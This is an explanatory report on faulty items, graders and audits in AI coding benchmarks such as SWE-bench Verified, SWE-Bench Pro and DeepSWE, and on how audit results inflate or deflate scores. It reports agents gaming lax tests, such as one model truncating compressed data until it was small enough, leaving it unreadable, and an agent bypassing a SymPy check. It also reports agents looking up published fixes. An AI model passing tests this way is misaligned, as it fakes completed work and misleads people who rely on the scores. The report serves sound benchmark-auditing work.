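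Scoring retrieved answers as zero can also make a model look much weaker than it is. If Cursor had done this with Opus 4.8's passes on SWE-Bench Pro, the model would have scored about 32%, compared with the 73.0% it achieved when it could not look up the answers. An agent that looks up a published fix might have solved the problem without it, so an evaluator has to rerun the flagged items with the answer out of reach to find out.

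## What makes an item invalid, and how do audits find it?

Even an agent that can't look up the fix may get the wrong grade if the item is faulty. OpenAI traces many of the faults to the items' origins in real projects. Maintainers and contributors wrote the bug reports and tests for each other, often during a long discussion, and a test that checks one fix can grade a different one incorrectly.

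### Tests that reject correct answers

The SWE-bench Verified item pylint-4551 comes from Pylint, which checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name.

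The issue doesn't mention this function, and a system can repair the diagrams without it. But if the function is missing, the import fails, so Python can't load the test file and every test in it fails. The item got past SWE-bench's filter for tests that call newly introduced functions, and past the three developers who screened it for Verified.

In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) see this as a general weakness of tests taken from a single reference solution. Such tests also dictate which functions exist and how other code calls them, so they penalise a different design even if it works equally well. The researchers, all at the software company Tessl, prefer tests that accept several designs.

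Other tests check for behaviour that the instruction doesn't ask for. For example, sympy-18199 concerns a SymPy function that solves equations about remainders, of the form *x*ⁿ = *a* (mod *p*). When *a* was a multiple of *p*, the function left out the solution *x* = 0. The reference solution fixes this and two other issues in the same function, and makes the function work when *p* isn't prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the instruction describes only the missing solution. OpenAI found that models often added that solution correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

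Both faults lower scores, except for a system that remembers the fix or guesses the missing detail.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

In sympy-22714, a user turned off SymPy's automatic evaluation and tried to create the point (1, 2). SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates because its check for imaginary numbers failed whenever evaluation was off. An agent called CodeStory removed the error by skipping the check in that case. Its answer passed the tests, but with evaluation off, SymPy would now accept points whose coordinates are imaginary. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, use this item to show how an answer can pass the tests and still damage the program.

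Tests can also leave out part of what the instruction requires. In seaborn-3010, an item from a charting library, a function that fits a curve to data must handle missing values in *x* or *y*, but the test only covers data where both have missing values. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that an IBM agent had passed with code that raises an error when only *x* has missing values.

Sometimes the tests don't check the requested change. One SWE-Bench Pro item, taken from the forum software NodeBB, asks for a change that lets people register with an invitation but no email address. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random items from the benchmark, points out that the tests still supply an email address. The developers had only updated existing tests to match a change in how a function is called. Such tests can get through the benchmark's automatic filter, which only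 checks that they fail on the old code and pass on the new.

Low-coverage tests like these raise scores. They do more harm when an agent is good at finding shortcuts, but an agent can also benefit unintentionally if it overlooks the same case as the test writer.

### Instructions that mislead or give too much away

An instruction can contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library item whose instruction specifies one space where the hidden test requires two, so a system that follows the instruction fails.

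In flipt-cd2f3b0, the tests are wrong. Flipt lets companies switch features on for some users and off for others, according to rules such as "is one of" and "is not one of". Its developers originally made both rules behave the same way. One test checks whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects "false". The developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark had kept the earlier tests, so a system has to reproduce the bug to pass.

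Unlike contradictions, which lower scores, instructions that contain the solution raise them. The issue text of sympy-16669 included the exact code needed for the fix. In an item from the email service Tutanota, the instruction specified which function and block of code to change. Such an item may still grade every answer correctly, but Dan and colleagues treat it as defective because it tests whether a system can follow directions rather than whether it can find the problem.

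Trying to fix the fault in pylint-4551 can cause this one. SWE-Bench Pro's makers added lists of requirements so that the tests wouldn't depend on unstated names. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that many of these lists also describe parts of the reference solution that no test checks. Whoever writes the requirements has to include enough detail to make the tests fair without explaining how to do the work.

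### Faults in the environment and the grader

An item can have a clear instruction and good tests and still be impossible to pass. One item uses a test from Teleport, a program that controls access to servers. The test needs SoftHSM, a software substitute for the hardware that stores encryption keys, but the item's environment doesn't include SoftHSM. The test is skipped, and the grader counts a skipped test as a failure.

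In 16 other SWE-Bench Pro items, the tests that an answer has to pass include a whole file, so a correct answer fails if an unrelated test in that file fails. Limits on computing resources cause similar problems. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, examined defects in 28 items. In some of them, the reference solution or the agents' attempts hit the memory or disk limit.

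These faults may depend on where the evaluator runs the benchmark. Epoch AI uses only the 484 items of SWE-bench Verified that it has validated on its own infrastructure. At least one earlier run had solved 11 of the other 16. Leaving out these 16 items could change a score by up to 3.2 percentage points, though Epoch AI expects a much smaller effect.

Most environment faults lower scores, but a faulty grader can also raise them. SWE-bench's grader reads a log to determine which tests passed. In one Django item, a test's name and result were on different lines, and the grader recorded the test's description, "Regression for #9362", as its name. Yu and colleagues found wrong test names or missing tests in the records of 271 of the 500 Verified items. When they corrected the part that reads the logs, 79 answers that had counted as passes turned out to have failed.

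Dan and colleagues classified the 480 SWE-Bench Pro items they repaired or removed. They counted each item once, under the fault their main change addressed.

| Fault | Usual effect on scores | Items, out of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require names or behaviour that the instruction doesn't state | Lowers | 141 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Lowers | 15 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Raises | 34 |
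| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | Raises | 22 |
| Faulty grader or environment | Lowers | 247 |
| Other | Varies | 21 |

Probably fewer than 247 items had serious grading faults. For 223 of the 247, the only item-specific change was to the grading files, for instance to run the relevant tests instead of the project's entire test suite. For some of these items, the original files may have graded most answers correctly.

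### OpenAI's audits of Verified and Pro

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 items that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of these items. If any engineer reported a fault, another team checked it.

The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%). OpenAI judged that these faults made the items extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

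| Fault | Share of the 138 items | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of the implementation, as in pylint-4551 | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check unstated behaviour, as in sympy-18199 | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The 59.4% applies only to the items OpenAI audited. If the other 362 items were all sound, 16.4% of the whole benchmark would be faulty, but the true share could be higher. The selection also made false acceptances hard to find, because a model can easily pass an item with lax tests, and the engineers never saw the items that o3 passed every time.

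OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro began with an automated filter, which examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public items and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged items in two ways.

In one review, OpenAI had AI agents investigate each item several times, with access to its code and environment. The agents could run the tests, study how models had failed, and check whether nearby code settled an apparent ambiguity, since a good programmer can often work out an unstated detail from a project's conventions. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and confirmed that 200 items, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were broken.

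In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each item. OpenAI had trained them on the types of fault and on difficult cases. They formed an opinion from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis, to limit its influence. They then rated the severity of any faults and sent disagreements for further review. This process marked 249 items (34.1%) as broken.

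OpenAI's estimate of roughly 30% lies between the two results. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases for the types of fault that the agents reported. The engineers more often found several faults in one item. The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests, which were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 items), compared with 4.1% (about 30 items) in the agents' review.

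Neither review covered the 445 items that the filter had passed, so both totals exclude any faults in those items. However, Pro's filter checked for overly lax tests, which the selection for the Verified audit could hardly detect.

### Comparing the instruction with the tests

An auditor can find many faults just by reading an item. The auditor lists what the instruction requires and what the tests check, then looks for differences. Tests that check for something the instruction doesn't require may reject good answers, and untested requirements may let bad ones through.

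Dan and colleagues had an AI agent do this for every SWE-Bench Pro item. It also read the reference solution and looked for contradictions, copied solution details, missing files and test lists that named a whole file. After a person reviewed the results, 161 items were still suspect. The researchers had already revised many items by then, so this count doesn't estimate how many faults the original benchmark had.

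Language models have made this kind of reading cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a system that audited 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. The system also found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors confirmed, including some that made tasks unsolvable.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues applied the method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their agent reported a major fault, meaning one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of the coding tasks. It independently flagged pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, the two items OpenAI had used as examples. Average scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9% when the researchers excluded the tasks with reported issues. A rise would be expected if most of the faults caused good answers to fail, although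 the excluded tasks may also have been harder for other reasons.

Reading alone can't confirm that an apparent gap affects the grade, because a test that looks too strict may still accept every sensible answer. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, with one Claude and one GPT model. When either model flags a test as too strict, it has to confirm this by writing a reasonable alternative fix and showing that the test rejects it.

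In the audit, language models judged that the tests for 1,091 of the 2,265 tasks (48%) rejected valid fixes. Both models confirmed 963 of these, and only one confirmed the other 128. Running the code proves that the tests reject the alternative fix, but whether that fix satisfies the instruction is still the models' judgment.

### Reading failed attempts

Auditors can also have strong systems attempt an item and examine why they fail. If the failed answers do what the instruction asks, the item is probably invalid. It is especially informative when several systems make the same choice, because they may have found a natural reading of the instruction that the test author didn't consider.

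Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every SWE-Bench Pro item, testing each model in its own company's harness and in a simple shared one. They then used a language model to review each failed run, along with the submitted code, the tests and the grader's log, and to classify the failure as the fault of the system or the item.

One item came from Vuls, which scans computers for security holes. The system was instructed to use the name of an application's folder if it could find no other name. Two setups did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample`. The reference solution removes the `.app` ending, a step the instruction didn't mention. A reader could easily miss this mismatch in the item, but the failed answers made it obvious.

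This method flagged 54 items, including 39 that the comparison of instructions and tests had missed. Only 15 of the 200 items flagged in this round were found by both methods, so either one alone would have missed many of the suspected faults.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues also found more faults when their auditor could read recorded runs. On Terminal-Bench 2, the auditor found 14 of the 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had identified themselves.

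Failed attempts are most useful for finding invalid items when they come from strong systems, because most of a weak system's failures result from its own limitations rather than a flaw in the item. But even a strong system's failures can't reveal a test that accepts wrong answers. To find those tests, auditors have to check the answers that passed.

### Checking the answers that passed

The earliest studies did this by hand. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, October 2024) examined 251 answers that had passed the original SWE-bench. All came from GPT-4 running in a harness called SWE-agent, then a leading system. Three researchers independently compared each answer with the reference solution.

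SWE-Bench+ examined 251 patches by SWE-Agent with GPT-4 that had passed SWE-bench's tests. It attributed 78 of the passes (31%) to weak tests, which had accepted patches that were wrong, incomplete or changed the wrong part of the program. Another 82 (33%) were on items where the issue or its comments contained the solution. Counting only the remaining 91 reduced the system's score from 12.47% to 3.97%.

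Part of that drop comes from excluded passes rather than weak tests or leaked solutions. The 12.47% score counts 286 recorded passes, but the researchers left out 35 because the logs did not confirm that every test had passed. The 251 answers they read would give a score of 10.9%. GPT-4 might also have solved some of the 82 items without finding the solution in the text.

Reading every answer is slow and has to be repeated for each new system, whereas extra tests can be reused. Yu and colleagues generated such tests in June 2025 with GPT-4o, which read the issue and the existing tests, then narrowed down where a new test belonged, from the file to the function to the line. It wrote 61 versions for each item, at an average cost of $1.60.

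The researchers ran the new tests on the reference solution and on answers that had already passed the original tests. If the results differed, two researchers checked whether the original tests had missed something. They found inadequate tests in 36 items, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing answers to those 26 items, and 92 of those answers failed the new tests.

The extra tests and the corrected log reading exposed 345 wrong answers on SWE-bench Verified and the smaller SWE-bench Lite. The effect on individual scores was modest. Amazon's agent, which led the Verified leaderboard with 55.0%, fell to 53.6%, tying its nearest rival. The method works only for items that at least one agent has passed, and it can miss a mistake that none of the generated tests trigger.

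Wang, Pradel and Liu (March 2025) designed tests for each answer they examined. Their sample was 877 passing answers from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in the original fix, so the researchers first ran all of each project's tests. They found that 7.8% of the answers had broken something else, which lowered the systems' scores by an average of 4.5 points.

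They then looked for differences in behaviour between each answer and the reference solution. Their program traced which functions used the changed code, gave a language model both versions, and asked it to write a test that passed with one and failed with the other. The researchers ran each test 20 times on both versions to eliminate those with unstable results. They found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the answers.

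But an answer can differ from the reference solution without being wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 77 of these answers by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51, mostly because the issue did not specify what the program should do. They estimate that about 11% of all passing answers were wrong, which would inflate scores by roughly 6 points. If many of the 51 undecided were also wrong, the inflation would be considerably larger.

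### Results from newer systems

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this uncertainty by basing the new tests on the instruction and using the reference solution only to check them. They audited 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks and judged 1,545 of them (34.4%) to violate the instruction. Removing those passes reduced the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

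In one DeepSWE item, the system had to produce compressed data smaller than an earlier version, but the test compared only the sizes. One model passed by cutting off the end of the data until it was short enough, which made the file unreadable.

The share of passes that Yao and colleagues rejected varies widely between benchmarks. By this measure, DeepSWE seems the worst of the three in the table below, although its makers wrote its tests specifically for grading. But this share also depends on how many correct answers the systems produced, so the last column estimates *a*, the share of wrong answers that the tests accepted. This estimate assumes that the audit's verdicts are right and that every answer that failed the original tests was wrong.

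| Benchmark | Attempts | Passes | Passes judged wrong | Share of passes judged wrong | Estimated *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |

On this estimate, the three sets of tests accepted wrong answers at similar rates. DeepSWE has a larger share of wrong passes mainly because more of its attempts were wrong. The comparison is rough, since the attempts came from different models. The true value of *a* would also be higher if the original tests had rejected some correct answers. This effect could matter most for Verified, where relatively few attempts failed.

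Yao and colleagues' results also suggest that low-coverage tests are more common in SWE-Bench Pro than OpenAI's audit indicated. They ran two attempts per item, so the 219 wrong passes must come from at least 110 items, or 15% of the benchmark. OpenAI's engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4%. The difference may arise because an auditor who writes tests for a particular answer finds mistakes that a reader of the item wouldn't think of, or holds answers to a stricter standard.

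### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Code can pass even good tests and still not be good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 items from SWE-bench Verified. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change into the project, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

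Maintainers don't always agree about what to merge, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by this figure, so a system with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the systems still scored 24 points higher on average from the automatic tests than from the maintainers, down from 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

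The maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the reported problem, and others because they broke unrelated code. In both cases the tests had accepted a wrong answer, so the item was invalid. The maintainers also rejected changes because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Such a change can still satisfy the instruction, so passing it isn't necessarily an error, but the benchmark is then measuring something narrower than whether the project would use the code.

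METR also had the maintainers review 31 changes, across 27 items, that had failed the tests. They found only one item where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI counted far more overly strict tests, but the two results don't directly contradict each other, because OpenAI asked whether the tests would reject a correct answer, whereas METR checked whether the answers the tests had rejected were correct.

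METR tested models released between 2024 and late 2025. Human contributors can normally respond to criticism, but the models had no chance to. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR thinks better instructions and feedback could fix many of the quality problems, so the result doesn't show the limit of what the models can do.

Maintainers can overlook problems too, and security holes are easy to miss in a review. Kadam tested recent agents on SusVibes, a benchmark that checks both whether code works and whether it is secure. On about four in ten tasks, leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure. A benchmark that tested only whether the code worked would have passed it.

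## How reliable are the audits?

Published estimates of how many items are faulty vary widely, even for the same benchmark. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the items in SWE-bench Verified were invalid. Eight months later, OpenAI reviewed 138 items and found 82 faulty. Those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark. For SWE-Bench Pro, estimates range from 15% to 66%. Much of the variation comes from which items the auditors examined and what they counted as a fault, but auditors also disagree about the same items.

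### Starting from the failures

Brand and Denain took the five best submissions on the Verified leaderboard and found 85 items that none of them had solved. They reviewed 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the other unsolved items were invalid at the same rate, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. Applying that rate to items that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%. They judged strictly because they wanted an upper bound. For example, they counted an item as invalid because its issue mentioned a problem with negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes.

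OpenAI's minimum of 16% is higher than this upper bound. One likely reason is that OpenAI had at least six engineers look for faults in each item. Brand and Denain also assumed that an item was sound if three of the five submissions had solved it, but a system can pass a faulty item by guessing or remembering the missing detail. Epoch AI, which published their estimate, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

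Overly strict tests are probably rarer among the 362 items that OpenAI didn't audit. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* measured how such faults vary with difficulty by giving a small model eight attempts at each task in the SWE-Gym training collection. In a sample of 512 tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes on 74% of the tasks that the model never solved, but on only 20% of those it sometimes solved. Auditing the items that models repeatedly fail is therefore an efficient way to find faulty ones, but a poor way to estimate how many the whole benchmark contains.

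By contrast, the same researchers found that about 26% of passing answers were wrong, and the share was between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty. This count was conservative because it included only answers that a program could show had broken something that worked before. An audit that starts from failures will miss many of these wrong answers because they pass.

Choosing items at random avoids these problems. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, an independent auditor posted a review of 100 randomly chosen items from the benchmark, with analysis by Claude. Lax tests were among the most common faults, and the auditor urged readers not to switch to Pro. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation more than four months later. With a sample of that size, any percentage could be off by about 10 points, but the review was still enough to show that the benchmark had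 a serious problem.

Auditors who use a filter can check it by sampling the items it passed. The SWE-Gym researchers fully investigated 79 randomly chosen tasks that their first check had cleared, and found that two had tests that rejected correct fixes. A similar sample of the 445 Pro items that OpenAI's filter passed would show roughly how many faults the filter missed.

### Would another auditor agree?

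In OpenAI's two reviews of Pro, the agents marked 200 of the 286 flagged items as broken and the engineers marked 249. OpenAI published these totals but not how many items the two lists share. At least 163 items must be on both lists, because the totals add up to 449 and only 286 items were flagged. Items that both reviews marked as broken therefore make up at least 22% of the benchmark, and items that at least one review marked make up at most 39%.

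The two reviews also matched on the type of fault in 74% of cases. Some of these matches may be due to chance, because the engineers could give an item several labels and there were only four main types. If they had picked two of the four at random for each item, they would have included the agents' choice half the time.

Cohen's kappa is a standard way to allow for chance agreement. If *A* is the share of cases on which two auditors agree and *E* is the share expected by chance, then

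κ = (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Jarmak gives an example in which two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 90 of them. They would agree on 82 by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.44.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* gives enough detail to calculate kappa, but OpenAI's published figures don't. Of 1,854 passing answers, Claude marked 705 as wrong and GPT marked 1,088, with 656 on both lists. They agreed on 74% of the answers, but chance would have produced 48%, so kappa was 0.50. They agreed much more on which tasks had tests that might reject a correct fix, with a kappa of 0.80. This is probably because an auditor can point to the line of a test that is too strict, while finding a mistake in a program that passes its tests means thinking of a case they don't cover.

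Two models can also agree on a wrong verdict. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the verdicts without knowing what the models had decided, and both confirmed 33 of the 45 flagged test lines. They confirmed all eight from tasks that the small model had never solved, but only 25 of the 37 from tasks it had sometimes solved. The models' verdicts are therefore least reliable on items whose faults are hardest to spot.

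Repairing a supposed fault tests the audit's verdict more directly. When the researchers added the missing requirement to a task's instruction, the small model solved the task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. When they retested the model on unchanged tasks, its results stayed the same. In one case, adding one sentence raised its successes from zero to seven. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra help, but the researchers had rejected repairs that gave away the solution.

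Human reviewers often overrule automated flags. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues flagged 200 items (OpenAI's agents also flagged 200, in a separate audit). Their engineers rejected the flags on 45 items. Of those, 26 had been flagged because the instruction supposedly gave away the solution, more than the 22 items with that fault in the final count. When instructions are as detailed as Pro's, an auditor can easily mistake a necessary detail for a leak.

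An earlier automated check by the same team flagged 387 items, or 53% of the benchmark. Raw flag counts are therefore likely to overstate the number of broken items, unless the auditor also missed many faults.

### Why estimates for SWE-Bench Pro run from 15% to 66%

The main estimates for the 731 public items count different things:

| Auditor | What the figure counts | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
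| A programmer who audited the whole public set and posted the result online | Items that are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow | 15–24% |
| OpenAI's agents, with a researcher | Items with a serious fault of any kind | 27.4% |
| OpenAI's engineers | Items with a serious fault of any kind | 34.1% |
| Dan and colleagues | Items repaired or removed for any reason | 66% |

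The lowest estimate leaves out lax tests, which make an item easier to pass, while OpenAI's estimates include them. Excluding the items whose main fault was lax tests lowers OpenAI's estimates to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the programmer's range.

The 66% figure counts all 480 items that Dan and colleagues repaired or removed. In 223 of these, they changed only the items' own grading files. They list another 15 whose instructions they reworded without fixing a defect, and six that they removed even though no flag against them had held up. Excluding these groups leaves 236 items, or 32% of the benchmark, which is within OpenAI's range.

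This calculation is only approximate. Some of the 223 changes fixed faults that could fail a correct answer, such as test runs that ran out of memory. But many of the repaired instructions needed only a short addition, such as an exact value or the order of a list, and a lenient auditor might have accepted the original. The two teams could also have reached similar totals while disagreeing about particular items. Still, the estimates conflict much less than the headline figures do.

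### Datacurve's check of the graders

Datacurve measured how often graders give the wrong verdict, rather than how many items are faulty. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 random items each from SWE-Bench Pro and its own benchmark, DeepSWE. Ten model configurations attempted each item three times, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each answer solved the problem, and Datacurve compared these judgments with the graders' verdicts.

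| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passed an answer that the judge considered wrong | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Grader failed an answer that the judge considered correct | 24.0% | 1.1% |

VentureBeat reported that Pro's graders accepted wrong answers 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Both figures must be shares of all attempts, because Datacurve put the total disagreement on Pro at 32%, about the sum of the two. If 8.5% were the share of wrong answers accepted and 24% the share of correct answers rejected, the total would be an average of the two, weighted by the numbers of wrong and correct answers, and couldn't be higher than 24%.

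The error rates would then be higher than the press report suggests. If the grader passed half of the attempts, for example, the judge would rate 65.5% of attempts correct (50 − 8.5 + 24), so the grader would have rejected 37% of the correct answers and accepted 25% of the wrong ones. The exact rates depend on the pass rate in Datacurve's sample.

The 900 attempts also provide less evidence than 900 independent attempts would, because they cover only 30 items. If an item's test requires an unstated function name, it may reject correct answers from all ten configurations. In the extreme case where each item's test is either always or never at fault, the 24% could be off by about 15 points in either direction. Treating the attempts as independent would wrongly reduce that margin to about 3 points.

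Datacurve's finding that Pro has many grading errors fits OpenAI's audit. Datacurve's figures for DeepSWE are harder to believe. In Yao and colleagues' audit, wrong answers that had passed made up 20% of all DeepSWE attempts, compared with Datacurve's 0.3%. On Pro they made up 15%, compared with Datacurve's 8.5%.

Differences between the samples could explain some of the gap between 0.3% and 20%, but probably not all of it. Yao and colleagues may have applied a stricter standard, or Datacurve's judge may have missed mistakes that only appear when someone runs the code. A judge that misses the same unusual cases as the test writers will agree with the tests even when both are wrong. People would need to review a sample of the disputed answers to settle this.

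Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran a simpler check without a model five days after the benchmark's release. Kim submitted each of the 113 reference solutions to its own grader, which should have passed it. At first, all 113 failed. Kim suspected a setup problem and found that the test machine lacked software the graders needed.

After Kim installed it, four reference solutions still failed, even when run alone. Kim could not tell whether the items were broken, their tests gave inconsistent results, or their software had changed since Datacurve built the environments. Two weeks later, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reported that Datacurve had removed inconsistent tests and fixed problems caused by changes in software that some items relied on. Pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those of the first version.

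Kim's result doesn't directly contradict Datacurve's low error rates, because a random sample of 30 items would miss all four of these about 29% of the time. But checking every reference solution took less than an hour and cost under a dollar, so there is little reason to use a sample for that test.

### How many grades does a faulty item change?

A benchmark with 30% broken items can have fewer than 30% wrong grades, because an overly strict test still rejects wrong answers and a lax test still accepts right ones.

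To measure part of this effect, the SWE-Gym researchers took 20 tasks that the small model sometimes solved but whose tests rejected correct fixes, removed the disputed checks and regraded the failed attempts. Of 515 failed attempts, 153 (30%) now passed. The others still failed, so the disputed checks weren't the only reason they had failed. A stronger model would probably have had more of its correct answers rejected.

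Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *CodeAssay*, show how scores change when auditors fix both kinds of fault. CodeAssay is a benchmark of 185 short Python tasks, with reference solutions averaging about 20 lines. A researcher who hadn't written the tasks tried to break each reference solution and to find wrong answers that the tests would accept. Of the first 138 tasks, 87 had at least one defect. The most common defect was lax tests, and in 59 tasks the researcher got an incorrect solution to pass. In 28 tasks, the tests required something that the description didn't mention.

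After the repairs, the researchers graded existing model answers with both the old and new tests. They compared 1,890 grades, from 14 combinations of model and prompt on 135 tasks. The new tests changed 170 of the grades (9.0%), turning 83 passes into failures and 87 failures into passes.

These changes nearly cancelled out overall, so the average score rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%. But they did not cancel out for each model. Under the standard prompt, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points, which the average doesn't show.

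The models wrote their answers from the repaired task descriptions, so some answers may have failed the old tests only because the description had changed. The 9.0% may therefore overstate how often the old benchmark would have misgraded an answer. CodeAssay's tasks are also much shorter than those in SWE-Bench Pro, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

### What do the auditors stand to gain?

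Almost all of these auditors have an interest in the result. OpenAI's models are scored on these tests, so a finding that an item is broken can excuse one of their failures. OpenAI also chose the items for its Verified audit based on where its model o3 had failed. This made it more likely to find faults that had lowered its own model's score than faults that affected only competitors' models. But OpenAI had organised the screening of Verified and recommended Pro, so both audits also exposed its own earlier mistakes.

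Datacurve published its comparison when it launched DeepSWE, a rival to SWE-Bench Pro. Its criticism of Pro is easier to trust than its praise for DeepSWE. OpenAI and Scale AI also found many faults in Pro, but Yao and colleagues' results contradict Datacurve's claim that DeepSWE's tests almost never accept wrong answers.

Scale AI owns SWE-Bench Pro and hired the engineers who decided which flags were justified. It has a reason to reject flags and keep as many items as it can, but it also wants the new edition to look thoroughly repaired, which is a reason to report many changes. It is hard to say which way these opposing interests would bias the count.

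Publishing the evidence for each item makes an auditor's motives matter less. The SWE-Gym researchers released their verdicts with the alternative fixes and programs that support them, so a sceptic can check each verdict.

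## Why did pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro rise from 23% to 80% in eight months?

In an audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public items to be broken. The audit also notes that leading models' pass rate on these items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models certainly improved over that period, but different companies produced the two scores under different conditions, and a model that passes 80% of the items must be passing some of the broken ones.

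### Which systems scored 23.3% and 80.3%?

OpenAI doesn't name the systems behind the two scores, but both match published results. OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored 23.3% at its medium reasoning setting. Deng and colleagues released the benchmark on 19 September 2025. For the launch results, they ran GPT-5 in the SWE-agent harness and stopped each attempt after it had taken 50 turns or spent $2.

The 80.3% comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 9 June, which covers two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, some of which Anthropic lifts in Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%, although The Decoder attributed the higher figure to Fable 5. Anthropic averaged five runs at its maximum reasoning setting. In describing the test, Anthropic doesn't name the harness, give a turn or spending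 limit, or say whether the agent could use the internet.

The two announcements were nearly nine months apart. GPT-5 had already come out in August 2025, so the models themselves were ten months apart.

The rise also describes only the best model at each date. Anthropic's comparison table from June 2026 lists its own Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2%, while the best OpenAI and Google models in the table, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.6% and 54.2%.

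### How much came from larger budgets and other harnesses?

Scale later reran GPT-5 with 250 turns and no spending limit, so part of the rise can be separated from any change of model.

| Model | Conditions | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Medium reasoning, 50 turns, $2 | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 | High reasoning, 50 turns, $2 | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | High reasoning, 250 turns, no spending limit | 41.8% |
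| Claude Mythos 5 | Maximum reasoning, limits not stated | 80.3% |

GPT-5 gained 18.5 points from more reasoning and a larger budget, nearly a third of the 57-point rise. The other 38.5 points include the improvement in models and any effects of different harnesses, training on similar tasks and leaked answers. This split is approximate because GPT-5 scored only 36.3% in Scale's initial rerun under the looser limits, and a newer model might gain more or less from the same increase in budget.

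The harness can affect scores as much as the budget does. CAIS ran several models in Terminus-2, a harness that gives an agent only a command line. It also ran the OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and compared the results with the developers' published scores.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
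| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The OpenAI models did better in OpenAI's harness, and the small ones gained most. For the original GPT-5, the gap between the two harnesses was about 25 points. But developers' own scores aren't always the highest. Anthropic had reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, and CAIS got 56.7% when it ran the model in Terminus-2. The two results for Opus 4.5 were almost the same.

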